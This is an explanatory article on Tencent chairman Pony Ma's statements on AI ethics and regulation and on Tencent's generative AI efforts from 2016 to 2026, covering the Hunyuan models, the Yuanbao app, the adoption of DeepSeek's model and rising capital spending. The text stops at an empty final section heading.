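# Pony Ma of Tencent on generative AI and its regulation in China

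## Ma's career, Tencent's early AI work and his proposals on AI ethics before 2023

Ma Huateng, known in English as Pony Ma, co-founded the Chinese technology company Tencent and is its chairman and chief executive. Since September 2023, Tencent has released its own generative AI models, which produce text, images, code or other content in response to a request. By then, Ma had been speaking publicly about AI for more than six years and had spent ten years as a deputy in China's national legislature, where he proposed ethics rules for AI.

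Ma comes from Shantou, in Guangdong province. He entered university in 1989 with a strong interest in space and physics, but a career in physics would most likely have meant teaching, which appealed to him less, according to a Beijing management school, Tsinghua SEM, in its account of a talk he gave there in October 2016. He took a degree in computer science at Shenzhen University instead, wrote software for pagers, and founded Tencent with four partners in 1998. The company started with a desktop chat program, later named QQ, and listed its shares in Hong Kong in 2004. Tencent's *腾讯可持续社会价值报告 2025* (2025), a report on its social programmes, lists its current businesses as messaging and social platforms with more than a billion users, games and other digital content, and marketing, cloud and financial technology services for companies. In 2018 games and social media still brought in two-thirds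 of revenue, the South China Morning Post reported. The messaging, payment and services app Weixin, called WeChat outside mainland China, passed a billion monthly users that year.

### AI at Tencent before ChatGPT

At an event in Shenzhen in April 2017, Ma said that the search company Baidu was ahead in AI and that "Tencent still lags far behind" (Li and An, 2017, *Tencent's AI ambition is visible as it challenges Bytedance, Baidu and Alibaba*). He also said that three teams inside Tencent were competing to build programs that play the board game Go, and he argued that nobody gets far in AI without commercial uses for it.

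The company's central research group, the AI Lab, was a year old at the time. *AI technology development and applications in healthcare by Tencent* (Wang, 2018), a set of slides from the lab, dates its founding to April 2016 and the opening of a second site in Seattle to May 2017. By September 2018 the lab had 70 research scientists and 300 application engineers, a ratio that fits Ma's remark about commercial uses. In November 2017 Tencent used "AI in all" as the slogan of its partner conference in Chengdu. *Tencent to step up AI-related efforts* (He, 2017) describes a product shown there, an in-car system that plans routes, orders meals and finds parking. Tencent also presented a voice assistant and offered outside developers access to its algorithms and data.

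The best known of these early systems was Miying, which Tencent launched in August 2017. Miying reads medical images and flags suspicious cases for a doctor to examine. It began with early oesophageal cancer, where Li and An give its accuracy as 90%. That figure alone is little guide to how well Miying works in screening, where most people are healthy and a system can score well while missing many of the sick. Tencent then extended it to lung nodules, breast cancer and diabetic eye disease, and in November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology chose the company to build a national platform for AI in medical imaging. In March 2018 Ma proposed bringing AI-assisted diagnosis to poorly served regions first. A year later he wrote a chapter on the subject, Ma (2019), in *Application of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data in China's Healthcare Services*. The chapter starts from the pressure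 that an ageing population puts on Chinese hospitals.

On 30 September 2018 Tencent announced its first company-wide reorganisation in six years. Caixin Global's *Tencent Refocuses on Business Customers in Major Overhaul* (2018) gives the reasons. Quarterly profit had just fallen for the first time in 13 years. Regulators, worried about children's gaming, had capped the number of new releases. In cloud computing, Alibaba held 45% of the Chinese market in 2017, against Tencent's 10%. Tencent merged three consumer divisions, cut its business groups from seven to six and created a new one, the Cloud and Smart Industries Group, to sell computing and data services to companies. Zhang Zhidong, a co-founder, blamed the old structure for part of Tencent's lag in AI, saying the divisions launched products quickly but shared too little technology and data. A new technical committee was to coordinate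 research across the divisions, but Tencent did not merge its AI teams until years later.

Ma described the change as a move into the "industrial internet", his term for the use of networks, data and AI inside companies and public services rather than in consumer apps. He said in the press release (Tencent, 2018) that technology would serve as Tencent's "innovation engine" now that AI and 5G were arriving. At this stage, then, Ma saw AI as a way to improve existing products and win business customers.

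### The four questions

Two weeks before the reorganisation, on 17 September 2018, Ma spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Chinese text is in CDA Data Analyst (2018), *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, a compilation of the day's speeches. Much of the speech is promotional. As he spoke, a Tencent system translated his Guangdong-accented Mandarin into English on a screen beside him without human help, and he told the audience that this took a good deal of courage.

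He also said that AI research crosses borders, and compared the rivalry between China and the United States to an Olympic contest in which each side spurs the other on. He expected American technology and China's many practical uses for AI to complement each other for a long time. AI would also let Tencent connect people with objects and services, he said, so that a network of billions of points could grow to hundreds of billions. For society, he thought AI might become a "master key" that releases the potential of every earlier tool, and that it would bring unprecedented challenges. As an example, he said Chinese criminals were already using AI to hide the spread of computer viruses and to target online fraud more precisely.

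Xu (2018), in *Tencent's Pony Ma Calls For New AI Safeguards at Global Industry Forum*, gave English readers a slightly stronger impression than the Chinese text supports. Ma's point about safeguards was that such crime forces security teams to change their methods, and he followed it with praise for Tencent's own team, which uses AI to track the criminals. He did not ask for new regulation in the speech. He closed with four questions for people who work on AI anywhere in the world:

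- Knowable (可知): can algorithms become clear, transparent and explainable?
- Controllable (可控): how can people keep AI from harming individuals or humanity as a whole, and must a specific person still answer for the decisions an AI makes?
- Usable (可用): can as many people as possible use AI and share its benefits, so that no technological divide opens up?
- Reliable (可靠): can AI repair its own flaws fast enough to be safe, stable and dependable?

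Ma introduced the questions with the idiom of throwing out a brick to attract jade, a modest way of inviting better ideas from others, and he answered none of them. *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018) also reported them as questions to the industry. Each Chinese term begins with the character for "can", so Ma was asking what could be achieved. He left open what developers owe people if those goals can't be met.

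Ma's staff supplied the answers. Jason Si, dean of the company's policy research arm, the Tencent Research Institute, translated the four terms as available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable, or "ARCC", which he pronounced "ark" after Noah's. He also turned them into principles about what AI *should* be. On explainability, the institute retreated somewhat from Ma's clear and transparent algorithms. It preferred "explanation rather than technological transparency", with different amounts of information for different audiences and some allowance for intellectual property. Under reliability it added testing, privacy and "political security", which in Chinese official usage refers above all to the security of Communist Party rule. Under control it added a precautionary principle for any future AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence in general. It did not directly answer Ma's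 sharpest question, whether a specific person must be accountable for a machine's decision, though it did call for relief for people whom AI harms.

In May 2019 the World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* presented the principles to international readers as Ma's own, crediting him with proposing "an ethical framework for AI governance". The article placed that framework at the least restrictive end of a range that extends through binding standards and criminal law to international treaties. It also argued that fear of human extinction should not stop people from pursuing the technology. Neither point is in the Shanghai speech. Ma supplied the four headings and the questions under them, and it would be a mistake to quote the rest as his opinion.

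Ma's speech on connected cars of 18 October 2018, printed in full in Tencent's *Ma Huateng* (2018), is a better guide to what worried him. He said that AI and the internet had brought "new risks and challenges", and that security in a car is "a matter of life and death". Researchers at a Tencent laboratory had taken remote control of a moving Tesla, slammed on its brakes and opened its boot, then reported the flaws to the manufacturer. Fraud, viruses and car hacking all involve people misusing or breaking into a system. Ma's question about harm to humanity as a whole goes beyond these, but he did not say in either speech how such harm might come about.

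### Global governance and "Tech for Good"

When Ma returned to the Shanghai conference on 29 August 2019, during the trade dispute between China and the United States, he went beyond the questions he had asked before and urged cooperation. "No country today owns all the resources, technologies and capabilities required" for a new industrial revolution, he said, according to Qiu (2019), in *AI Needs Global Control, Geopolitical Spats Must Be Overcome*. He added that separating industries and technologies would damage everyone's long-term interests. He wanted global governance of AI, an ethical bottom line and a code of self-discipline for companies, but did not say what body should govern AI or what it might forbid. Tencent, which had a laboratory in Seattle, also had a business interest in keeping the two countries' technology sectors connected.

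In the same speech, Ma said that AI was developing from a specialist into a generalist, according to *马化腾:人工智能正在不断向人类社会靠近* (2019), a report by the news site Sina Tech (新浪科技). As evidence, he cited a program that plays Tencent's game Honor of Kings, in which he put the complexity of the decisions at 10 to the power of 20,000. He reasoned that if AI could cope with a virtual world like that, its use in the physical world was something to look forward to. This inference was optimistic, because a game has fixed rules and lets a program practise without real-world consequences.

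Ma most often described his general position as "Tech for Good" (科技向善). On 6 May 2019, at a government-backed summit on digital development, he said he hoped it would become Tencent's vision and mission. *马化腾再谈“科技向善”* (Chen, 2019) summarises his explanation that people should use technology well and not abuse it, and that technology should solve the problems its own development creates. Tencent adopted the phrase later that year. *Tencent Wants to be the Good Guy* (Zhou, 2019) notes that the company's earlier vision was to become "the most respected Internet enterprise". The new mission, stated in its social responsibility report (Tencent, 2019), paired value for users with tech for good. Tencent's current AI principles, published on its website, still name Tech for Good as their foundation. The phrase is a weak test of any particular product because it states only an aim, and the company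 itself judges whether it has met it.

### Proposals to the National People's Congress

Ma raised these ideas as a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), the national legislature, whose nearly 3,000 members meet in full each March. Deputies may submit written proposals on any subject. Reuters' *Tencent boss to call for tighter governance on China's internet economy* (2021) explains that most are suggestions by individuals, which the parliament does not discuss. A proposal can draw attention to an issue, but it does not introduce a bill. Tencent has said that Ma submitted his proposals in a personal capacity, according to South China Morning Post's *China's 'two sessions': Tencent boss Pony Ma makes his mark* (2021).

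Ma served two five-year terms from 2013. By March 2022 he had submitted nearly 60 written proposals, according to Yu's *推进“数实融合” 引导技术资金真正流向实体领域* (2022). Whether or not he submitted them in a personal capacity, their subjects often matched Tencent's business. In March 2019, five months after the company reorganised around cloud services, Ma urged the country to speed up development of the industrial internet and encourage cloud computing in finance, health care, education and transport.

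Ma argued for basic research at the same session, according to Yicai Global's *Pony Ma Calls for Acceleration of Industrial Internet Development*. He called it the foundation of innovation and said local governments, companies, foundations and individuals should help the state pay for it. He also said the government should admit more private firms to major national science projects. By November 2020 the Tencent Foundation was itself sponsoring an award for scientists.

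Ma's fullest statement on AI rules before 2023 came the same month, in a proposal whose title translates as "Proposal on strengthening the ethics of science and technology and practising the idea of Tech for Good". He wrote that China's innovation strategy and digital-era competition "cannot live without technology ethics", and he named big data, AI and gene editing as fields that needed rules, according to South China Morning Post's *China's tech billionaires back ethical rules to guide development of AI*. Gene editing was a prominent concern because a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of gene-edited babies the previous November. Ma blamed the misuse of new technology on the pursuit of profit and a lack of regulation.

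According to Chen, Ma wanted regulators to write national ethics guidelines for new technologies with companies, academic bodies and the public. Industry would add its own ethics reviews, self-regulatory organisations and technical standards. Ma also wanted China to help write international rules, including a common global framework for the ethics of AI research and use.

Ma asked for faster work on two sets of legal rules. The first would govern how organisations collect, use and protect data, and would include action against abuse. The second would set safety standards for AI applications and target new crimes that exploit data and AI. He also wanted the authorities to explore "appropriate and reasonable" rules for AI's uses. His final proposals, on education, were ethics teaching, a digital literacy programme for the whole population, and interdisciplinary research.

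These recommendations were more concrete than the Shanghai questions, and a company could accept nearly all of them. Firms would help draft the guidelines and would partly police themselves. The recommendations in Chen's report do not include explainable algorithms or a specific person's duty to answer for an AI's decisions, both of which were prominent six months earlier. Still, Ma asked plainly for regulation. Speaking about data privacy during the session, he said that regulators should give guidance because "otherwise, the industry will be more chaotic" (Yang, 2019, *Internet Titans Pony Ma, Robin Li Offer Thoughts on Data Privacy*). Robin Li of Baidu submitted a separate proposal on AI ethics to the advisory body that meets alongside the NPC.

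That same month, the *China Media Bulletin* (2019) from Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, led with an analysis of how Tencent "does the Communist Party's bidding in China and abroad". Ma's recommendations, as Chen reports them, deal with data abuse and crime. They do not address Tencent's relationship with the Party or set limits on the state's own use of data or AI.

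### The platform crackdown and the loss of his seat

From 2020 to 2022 the Chinese authorities ran a campaign to rein in internet companies, while President Xi Jinping called for closer scrutiny of the very rich. Ma made no public appearances between August 2019 and March 2021, and he missed the NPC session of May 2020, citing his health.

When Ma reappeared, at a meeting of Guangdong deputies, he sided with the regulators. The South China Morning Post reported that he wanted the authorities to protect users' money through much stricter scrutiny of community group buying, apartment rentals, shared bicycles and online lending between individuals. He suggested government guidance and state-sponsored trials for online education, internet health care and financial technology, where Tencent had businesses.

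On 19 April 2021 Tencent committed an initial 50 billion yuan to a new division for "sustainable social value", and Tencent's *责任升级 价值共生* (2021) described that aim, along with its consumer and industrial businesses, as a foundation of the company. In an audio address to the World AI Conference in July, Ma talked about a project to find new stars, repeated the slogan "tech for good" and avoided mentioning the crackdown, according to South China Morning Post's *Tencent boss Pony Ma promotes 'tech for good' at Shanghai AI conference*. His proposals of March 2022, his last as a deputy, followed official priorities closely, and the subjects Yu lists do not include AI ethics. According to Yu, Ma asked the government to steer technology and capital into the real economy, warned of speculation around the metaverse and digital tokens, and made suggestions on rural education and carbon storage in coastal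 waters.

Ma was no longer in the legislature when the lists for its March 2023 session came out. Chip researchers and engineers had replaced internet founders, which Bloomberg interpreted as a sign of lingering distrust of private enterprise and of Beijing's focus on the technology race with the United States. Angela Zhang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, saw a "clear priority" for technological self-sufficiency and told Reuters, in a story carried by TechCentral, that makers of "hardcore technologies" were eclipsing consumer internet companies.

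That reading explains the lists as a whole better than it explains any one name on them. The Communist Party chooses deputies every five years, deputies can also resign, and Ma had completed two full terms. Members who were dropped have returned before. Tencent gave no immediate comment. Some internet executives kept their places, as did Liu Qingfeng, head of the AI company iFlytek, so the change was hardly a sign that the party disapproved of AI.

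It is also uncertain how much influence Ma lost by leaving the NPC. Bloomberg described the body as playing "a largely symbolic role" in Chinese decision-making, but credited Ma and Li with championing policies that Beijing later adopted and expected internet companies to have less influence without the two men there. It did not name the policies, and no document shows that Ma's 2019 ethics proposal shaped a particular rule. He had been out of the legislature for five months when China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services came into force on 15 August 2023.

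## Ma's 2023 argument for not hurrying, and the first Hunyuan model

At Tencent's annual shareholder meeting in May 2023, three months before those rules took effect, Ma took a question about AI and ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI had released the previous November. He said Tencent had at first taken AI for the kind of chance that internet companies get every ten years or so. After more thought, it had come to see AI as an opportunity that arises once in several hundred years, comparable to electricity in the industrial revolution. He then explained why Tencent was in no hurry.

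The Shanghai news site The Paper published these words, and other outlets repeated them. The Paper got them from an unnamed source, according to AAStocks' *騰訊(00700.HK)馬化騰:集團埋頭研發AI但不急於完成* (2023). English versions vary slightly. Deng and Jiang, in *China’s Big Tech bosses take different business approaches towards generative AI*, quote Ma as calling AI a "once-in-a-century" opportunity, which is weaker than the Chinese wording.

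Reports also disagree about the day. The fullest English account, by Li (2023), in *Pony Ma*, puts the meeting on a Thursday, which would be 18 May, while Deng and Jiang put it on the Wednesday. Tencent's *Poll Results for the 2023 Annual General Meeting* (2023) confirms that it took place on Wednesday 17 May. Ma told shareholders at the meeting that he would not rush the technology, but in Tencent's first-quarter results, published the same day, he said the company was investing in AI and cloud infrastructure and expected AI to be a "growth multiplier".

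### The light bulb argument

Ma reasoned that if AI is a change on the scale of electricity, it will play out over a very long time, so bringing out the light bulb a month earlier matters little. He thought it was more important to do solid work on algorithms, computing power and data, and even more important to find real uses for the technology. He said that many companies were "too hasty" and seemed to want to lift their share prices, which was not how Tencent did things. Li reports that he also told the meeting that a good company concentrates on its strengths and does not waste energy grabbing a share of fields where others are more expert.

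Tencent's president, Martin Lau, had made much the same case two months earlier. Nikkei Asia's *Tencent taps AI technology amid first annual revenue drop* reports him as saying that Tencent cared far more about getting its model right than about getting it out fast. Lau saw a chatbot as one application among many, and as a business opportunity that Tencent could build over time rather than a threat it had to tackle at once. Ma was therefore stating company policy, to which he added the history.

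The historical comparison is the weaker part of Ma's argument. Households got electric light whoever made the first bulb, so a month's delay mattered little to society. But a company competing for those households can lose the market to whoever arrives first. The size of the opportunity is also a reason to hurry, because if a chance like this comes once in several hundred years, missing it is a far greater loss than missing an ordinary one. Ma needed another reason to think a latecomer could still do well.

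Ma did not name the companies he thought were trying to raise their share prices. Soo reports in *China's Baidu makes AI chatbot Ernie Bot publicly available* that Baidu's shares rose by more than 3% when it opened the chatbot to the public that August, but this is poor evidence that Baidu released it for that purpose. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, had given another reason, which was that he expected to collect a huge amount of feedback from real users and use it to improve the model.

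### How late Tencent was

Baidu had opened Ernie Bot to invited users on 16 March 2023, two months before Ma spoke (Baidu, 2023). In early April Alibaba started an invitation-only test of its chatbot, Tongyi Qianwen, for corporate clients, and it formally unveiled the model on 11 April (Alibaba Cloud, 2023). Tencent did not show Hunyuan until 7 September, nearly six months after Baidu and five after Alibaba, a longer delay than the "month" Ma had mentioned.

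The early launches give some support to Ma's argument. According to Fortune (2023), Robin Li introduced Ernie Bot with a scripted video and did not give a live demonstration until October, when he showed a later version. Jiang, writing when Alibaba's test began, described the reception of Baidu's product as mixed. Neither company could open its chatbot to the public immediately. Baidu did so on 31 August, after official approval, and Alibaba on 13 September, after registration with the authorities, according to Caixin Global's *Alibaba Opens AI Model to Public* (2023). Judged by the date of public release, Tencent might have lost very little by waiting, since it received clearance for a public chatbot within days of Hunyuan's debut.

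But Tencent was slow to use that clearance for a consumer app. For months it offered its chatbot, Hunyuan Assistant, only through a website and a mini-program, a small application that runs inside WeChat. It released its first stand-alone chatbot app to the public on 30 May 2024, nine months after Baidu opened Ernie Bot to everyone.

### Hunyuan in September 2023

Tencent presented Hunyuan at its cloud conference in Shenzhen and offered it first to Chinese companies, which could test it and build their own applications on it. Tencent said the model had more than 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, and was trained on more than two trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Ye (2023), in *China's Tencent debuts large language AI model, says open for enterprise use*, compared the parameter count with the 175 billion of OpenAI's GPT-3 from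 2020 and the 70 billion of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Such figures give a rough idea of what a model costs to train and run but are a poor guide to how well it answers.

Jiang Jie, a Tencent vice-president, also said Hunyuan was better than ChatGPT at solving certain mathematical problems and at writing long texts. He said it could write an article of 4,000 words, while GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, managed 1,000, and that it had beaten GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, on the Chinese university entrance exam. Quartz's *Tencent's ChatGPT clone has a linguistic leg up* gives Hunyuan's score on a standard test of Chinese comprehension as 86.918, against 86.685 for an Alibaba model, with human participants just behind. A lead of less than a quarter of a point is weak evidence of which model people would find more useful.

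Tencent claimed that Hunyuan produced 30% fewer hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) than Llama 2. Llama 2 was trained mostly on English text, so it was easy to beat for a model built around Chinese.

Yicai Global's *China’s Tencent Unveils Its First General Large Language AI Model Hunyuan* reports Jiang as saying that Hunyuan did better than GPT-3.5 in many respects but still trailed GPT-4. He said large Chinese companies should develop their models step by step and be honest about the gap with foreign ones. He also counted more than 130 large language models in China by July and said that "a war of a hundred models has begun". Tencent, China's most valuable internet company, was entering the field after most of its competitors.

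Tencent's uses for Hunyuan closely matched Ma's priorities. The company said it had connected the model to 50 of its own products. In Tencent Meeting, its video-conferencing service, an assistant wrote the minutes. In Tencent Docs, the model drafted text and put it into standard formats, and in advertising it produced shopping guides for merchants. Tencent's programmers used it to write code and its customer service staff used it to answer queries, according to *Tencent unveils Hunyuan foundation AI model for enterprises* (Cao, 2023). Dowson Tong, who runs the cloud division, said the company had weighed the excitement of consumer chatbots against businesses' need to work efficiently, cut costs and protect their data.

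By late October, more than 180 applications were connected to Hunyuan, and Tencent said an upgraded version outperformed GPT-3.5 in Chinese, as TechNode's *Tencent claims Hunyuan AI model surpasses GPT-3.5 in Chinese in recent upgrade* (2023) reported. Tencent had also added an image generator for the general public. The number of applications shows that Tencent's product teams adopted the model quickly, but it doesn't measure how much their users liked it. GPT-3.5 was by then a generation behind, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March.

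### What Ma told staff in January 2024

Ma gave his own assessment on 29 January 2024, at Tencent's annual staff meeting in a Shenzhen stadium. He said Tencent could at last keep up with the first tier of companies. He did not place it at the very front, but said "at least we are not too behind". He wanted staff to make existing products more efficient by building Hunyuan into them, rather than rush out new AI products. He did not expect a very large "AI-native" application, one designed around AI from the start, to appear within the next year or two.

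The meeting was for employees only. The Chinese outlet Jiemian published parts of the speech online that day, and a person with direct knowledge confirmed them to Reuters, whose story BusinessLIVE carried. Two people in the stadium described other parts to the South China Morning Post. The financial news site Wallstreetcn ran a much longer version, close to a transcript. Its passage on AI has the same content and is one paragraph long. Ma spent far more of the speech on games, WeChat, the cloud business and corruption among staff. Several accounts agree, so the substance is fairly reliable, but the exact English wording depends on the translator.

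His forecast proved wrong. Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, had 155 million weekly users in the second week of December 2025, still within his two years. Sun (2026), in *Tencent's Pony Ma Finally Throws Down the Gauntlet in AI Battlefield*, takes that figure from the research firm QuestMobile, which ranks Doubao first among China's AI-native apps.

Seven weeks after the staff meeting, Ma described Hunyuan more favorably to shareholders. In his signed statement in Tencent's *Annual Report 2023*, dated 20 March 2024, he said Hunyuan had become "a top-tier foundation model" with superior performance in numerical reasoning and logic. Both descriptions can be true, because a company can be in the leading group and still trail its leaders. But Ma had less reason to flatter the product when speaking to staff.

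According to the same statement, Tencent had scaled Hunyuan up to around a trillion parameters with a "mixture of experts" design. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Its total size can therefore grow a great deal without a matching rise in the computation needed for each answer, so the jump from 100 billion parameters to a trillion overstates the increase in computation per answer.

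### Open-weight models and Yuanbao

In 2024 Tencent also began publishing some of its models as open weights, so that outsiders could run and adapt them. *Hunyuan-DiT* (2024) describes a model released in May that makes images from Chinese or English instructions. Its developers claimed the best results of any open-source model on Chinese instructions. In November Tencent released a mixture-of-experts language model with 389 billion parameters, of which it used 52 billion at a time. It could take in up to 256,000 tokens at once. In *Hunyuan-Large* (2024) its developers called it the largest and best-performing model of its kind and credited good training data, some of it synthetic, as well as its design and training methods. They hoped that debate among outside researchers would help them improve it. Tencent released open models for three-dimensional objects the same month and later counted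 more than three million downloads of them.

Tencent could win over developers with open weights, but it needed an app for the general public. Yuanbao, launched on 30 May 2024, ran on Hunyuan and offered ready-made assistants for practising English, translating and creating avatars. Its main advantage came from WeChat. According to VCPost's *China’s Tencent Joins Competitive Chatbot Market With New 'Yuanbao' AI Assistant* (2024), Yuanbao could search the articles that publishers post on WeChat's Official Accounts, which Baidu's and Google's search engines cannot reach.

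Tencent was entering a crowded market in the middle of a price war. TechNode's *Tencent launches AI app Yuanbao* (2024) reported that a week earlier the company had made the smallest version of Hunyuan free for developers and cut the price of a stronger one by at least half. Yet Ma's patience seemed to have done Tencent little harm up to that point, because most of the public had not yet chosen an assistant. Moomoo's *Tencent wants to start the AI era for all* cites QuestMobile's count of 73.8 million users for all such apps in China in March 2024, about one person in twenty.

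### Whether Tencent could afford to wait

The argument worked as a business plan only if Tencent could win users back from whoever reached them first. So far it has done badly. In the December 2025 figures that Sun cites, Yuanbao had 20.84 million weekly users, less than a seventh of Doubao's total, while the Chinese start-up DeepSeek had 81.56 million. Caixin Global's *Tencent Cloud Expands AI Agent Push as Yuanbao Races to Catch Rivals* (2026) reports that Yuanbao was still behind Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen app in June 2026, despite being the most heavily funded of Tencent's AI projects. A late start can't be the whole explanation for Yuanbao's position, because the Qwen app was newer and still got ahead.

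Ma was also counting on Tencent's existing apps to help a late product succeed, as WeChat had done for short video. Tencent had failed in that market before it built Video Accounts into WeChat, and Ma told staff in January 2024 that the service had given the company a solid foothold. Time spent on it more than doubled in 2023, but early that year the average user spent only about 30 minutes a day there, roughly 30% of the figure for its two main rivals, Nikkei Asia reported. Yuanbao had access to WeChat's articles from the first day and still came third. Sun suggests this is because Tencent hesitates to make drastic changes to an app that more than a billion people rely on.

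Talent and know-how were easier to acquire late. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, Tencent let selected Yuanbao users use DeepSeek's model instead of its own. Tencent could therefore offer a rival's work without having done the research. That December it made Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. But it could not get the experience its competitors had gained from their own users in this way, which was the benefit Robin Li had expected from an early release. Yao has since defended the company in terms close to Ma's, saying in June 2026 that "AI is a long-term game" (Zheng and Liao, *Tencent Pushes Back on AI Lag Criticism, Calling AI a ‘Long-Term Game’*). In November 2026, after the release of Hy4, his team said the model still had significant room for improvement.

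Sun's main objection is that AI rewards scale. In games and messaging, Tencent could let others make the mistakes and then overtake them with a better product and a huge audience. With AI models, Sun argues, computing power, data and talent build on one another, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. DeepSeek's second place suggests that a smaller company can still compete, so Sun probably overstates how permanent the advantage is.

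The evidence counts most heavily against Tencent on computing power, because Ma had named it as one of the things that mattered more than speed. In March 2023 Lau said that the company had stockpiled enough chips to create its own model. The United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips for China that October. In August 2026 Tong wrote in Tencent's internal magazine that a serious company-wide shortage of computing power had slowed both model training and product development (Zheng, 2026, *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑*). The American restrictions may account for part of that shortage. Tong maintained that an early start was perhaps not the most important thing, but Ma had already told staff in January 2026 that Tencent had moved too slowly.

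## How Ma changed course in 2025 and 2026

At Tencent's staff meeting in January 2025, Ma called for "integration" and "investment" in AI, according to Sun, after a more cautious speech the year before. Over the next two months Tencent put a competitor's model into its main products and announced it would spend more on AI infrastructure.

### DeepSeek's model in Yuanbao and WeChat

DeepSeek, a competing start-up in Hangzhou, released its R1 model in January 2025. R1 rivalled OpenAI's models and needed much less computing power. DeepSeek published the weights, so Tencent could run R1 on its own servers without buying access. In February, Tencent began offering R1 alongside its own Hunyuan model in its Yuanbao chatbot. It also added DeepSeek's technology to WeChat's search and to the shooting game Peacekeeper Elite, where an assistant teaches players to aim and fire.

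Tencent's Yuanbao briefly became the most downloaded free iPhone app in China, according to Bloomberg's *Tencent quickens AI spending after sales grew fastest since 2023* (2025). At a briefing in March, Ma told reporters that Tencent had adopted "a dual-core technical strategy" after careful consideration. He compared it to Tencent's games business, which publishes both its own titles and other companies' and tries to give players the best of each.

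The comparison is generous to Tencent, because a games publisher usually has exclusive rights to a licensed title in its market, whereas any of Tencent's rivals could also use DeepSeek's weights. Users could also go straight to DeepSeek's own app, which was far more popular than Yuanbao by December 2025. Tencent would have had little reason to promote an outsider's model so prominently if Hunyuan had been just as good, so it was tacitly admitting that Hunyuan was worse. The decision was still sensible, because Yuanbao's users did not have to wait for Hunyuan to improve.

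### Capital expenditure and the supply of chips

Tencent had begun to spend heavily before R1 appeared. It made almost half of its 2024 capital expenditure in the last three months of the year. The figures below come from Tencent's results, except the 2023 figure, which is calculated from the 221% rise in 2024 given in Quartr's *Tencent (700) Q4 2024 earnings summary*. It agrees with the $3.4 billion that Martin Lau gave for 2023 in a call that RTÉ (2025) reported.

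| Period | Capital expenditure (billion yuan) | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 23.9 | – |
| 2024 | 76.8 | +221% |
| 2025 | 79.2 | +3% |
| January to March 2026 | 31.9 | +16% |
| April to June 2026 | 52.8 | +176% |
| July to September 2026 | 81.4 | +527% |

Press reports give several totals for Tencent's capital expenditure in the first quarter of 2026. The table uses the 31.9 billion yuan from Tencent's *Announcement of the Results for the Three Months Ended 31 March 2026* (2026). The press also reported 37 billion yuan, which is the cash Tencent paid out during the quarter. The two figures can differ because companies often pay for equipment before or after they record it as capital expenditure. Tencent's definition of capital expenditure covers software, land, offices and some intellectual property as well as servers and data centres, so not all of the money went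 on AI.

Tencent's capital expenditure fell short of its plan in 2025. In March the company planned to spend a "low teens" percentage of revenue, but it spent 10.5% over the year. Spending fell to 13 billion yuan in the third quarter, about a third of its level at the end of 2024.

Tencent could have afforded more capital expenditure. In the last quarter of 2025 it spent as much on buying back its own shares, 19.6 billion yuan, as on capital expenditure, according to Tencent's *Announcement of the Annual Results for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* (2026). A shortage of chips is a likelier explanation for the limited spending than a lack of money. American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said in May 2026 that the cloud business had long lacked graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train and run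 most AI models. He said it had held back from renting them to customers so that Tencent's own teams had enough, and had lost revenue and market share as a result.

The controls affect training more than everyday use. Training a large model requires the most advanced chips, which only one or two suppliers make, while several Chinese suppliers compete on price to provide chips for running a finished model (inference). Tencent's managers explained this difference to investors in March 2026, according to Wallstreetcn's *Tencent conference call* (2026), and said they were renting computing power as well as buying foreign and Chinese chips. By November, Mitchell reported that Chinese chips could run Tencent's smaller model, Hy4 flash, efficiently. Yicai's *Tencent's Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reported that Lau was more cautious about training. He said the restrictions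 had reduced the advanced computing power available to Chinese companies, even when they rented or built it abroad, and that Tencent's next model might take longer as a result.

Tencent's capital expenditure in the first nine months of 2026 exceeded that of 2024 and 2025 combined. Lau said equipment prices were unusually high, so Tencent's computing power will have grown by less than the spending suggests.

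However, capital expenditure excludes Tencent's advance payments for computing power under long-term contracts, which the company records under operating cash flow. 智东西's *资本开支暴涨528%！腾讯继续加码AI，WorkBuddy登顶国内AI用量第一* (2026) puts these payments at 86 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2026 alone. Largely because of them, Tencent had negative free cash flow of 69.1 billion yuan that quarter. It went from net cash of 102.4 billion yuan a year earlier to net debt of 13.7 billion yuan at the end of September 2026. Mitchell expects cash spending to stay near its peak through 2027.

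### A new team for the models

Tencent reorganised its AI staff twice in little more than a year. In the March 2025 results release, Ma said the company had carried out the first reorganisation a few months earlier "to sharpen focus on both fast product innovation and deep model research" (Tencent, 2025). The second, at the end of 2025, was more extensive. Tencent set up new departments for AI infrastructure, AI data and a data computing platform, and Sun describes how it moved researchers, data and computing power from separate divisions such as WeChat, games and cloud to central control. Co-founder Zhang Zhidong had identified this separation as a problem seven years earlier.

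Tencent named Yao Shunyu chief AI scientist on 17 December 2025. He was 28 and had joined the company from OpenAI that summer. According to Caixin's *Tencent Bets Its AI Future on 28-Year-Old From OpenAI* (2026), he reports to Lau as chief scientist and to Lu Shan, who runs Tencent's engineering group, as head of the new departments for AI infrastructure and large language models. Yao became known for his research on agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. One of his methods, ReAct, has a model alternate between reasoning about a problem and acting on it, for instance by looking something up.

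Lau told investors in May 2026 that Tencent had started by "completely overhauling our foundation model team" around newly hired researchers and engineers (*TCEHY Q1 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). In February the new team rebuilt the systems for pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and reward. The team also collected more data and cleaned it better. Lau said Tencent was relying less on public benchmarks, which developers can game, and more on fresh exams, human testers and work inside its own products.

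### What Ma told staff and shareholders in 2026

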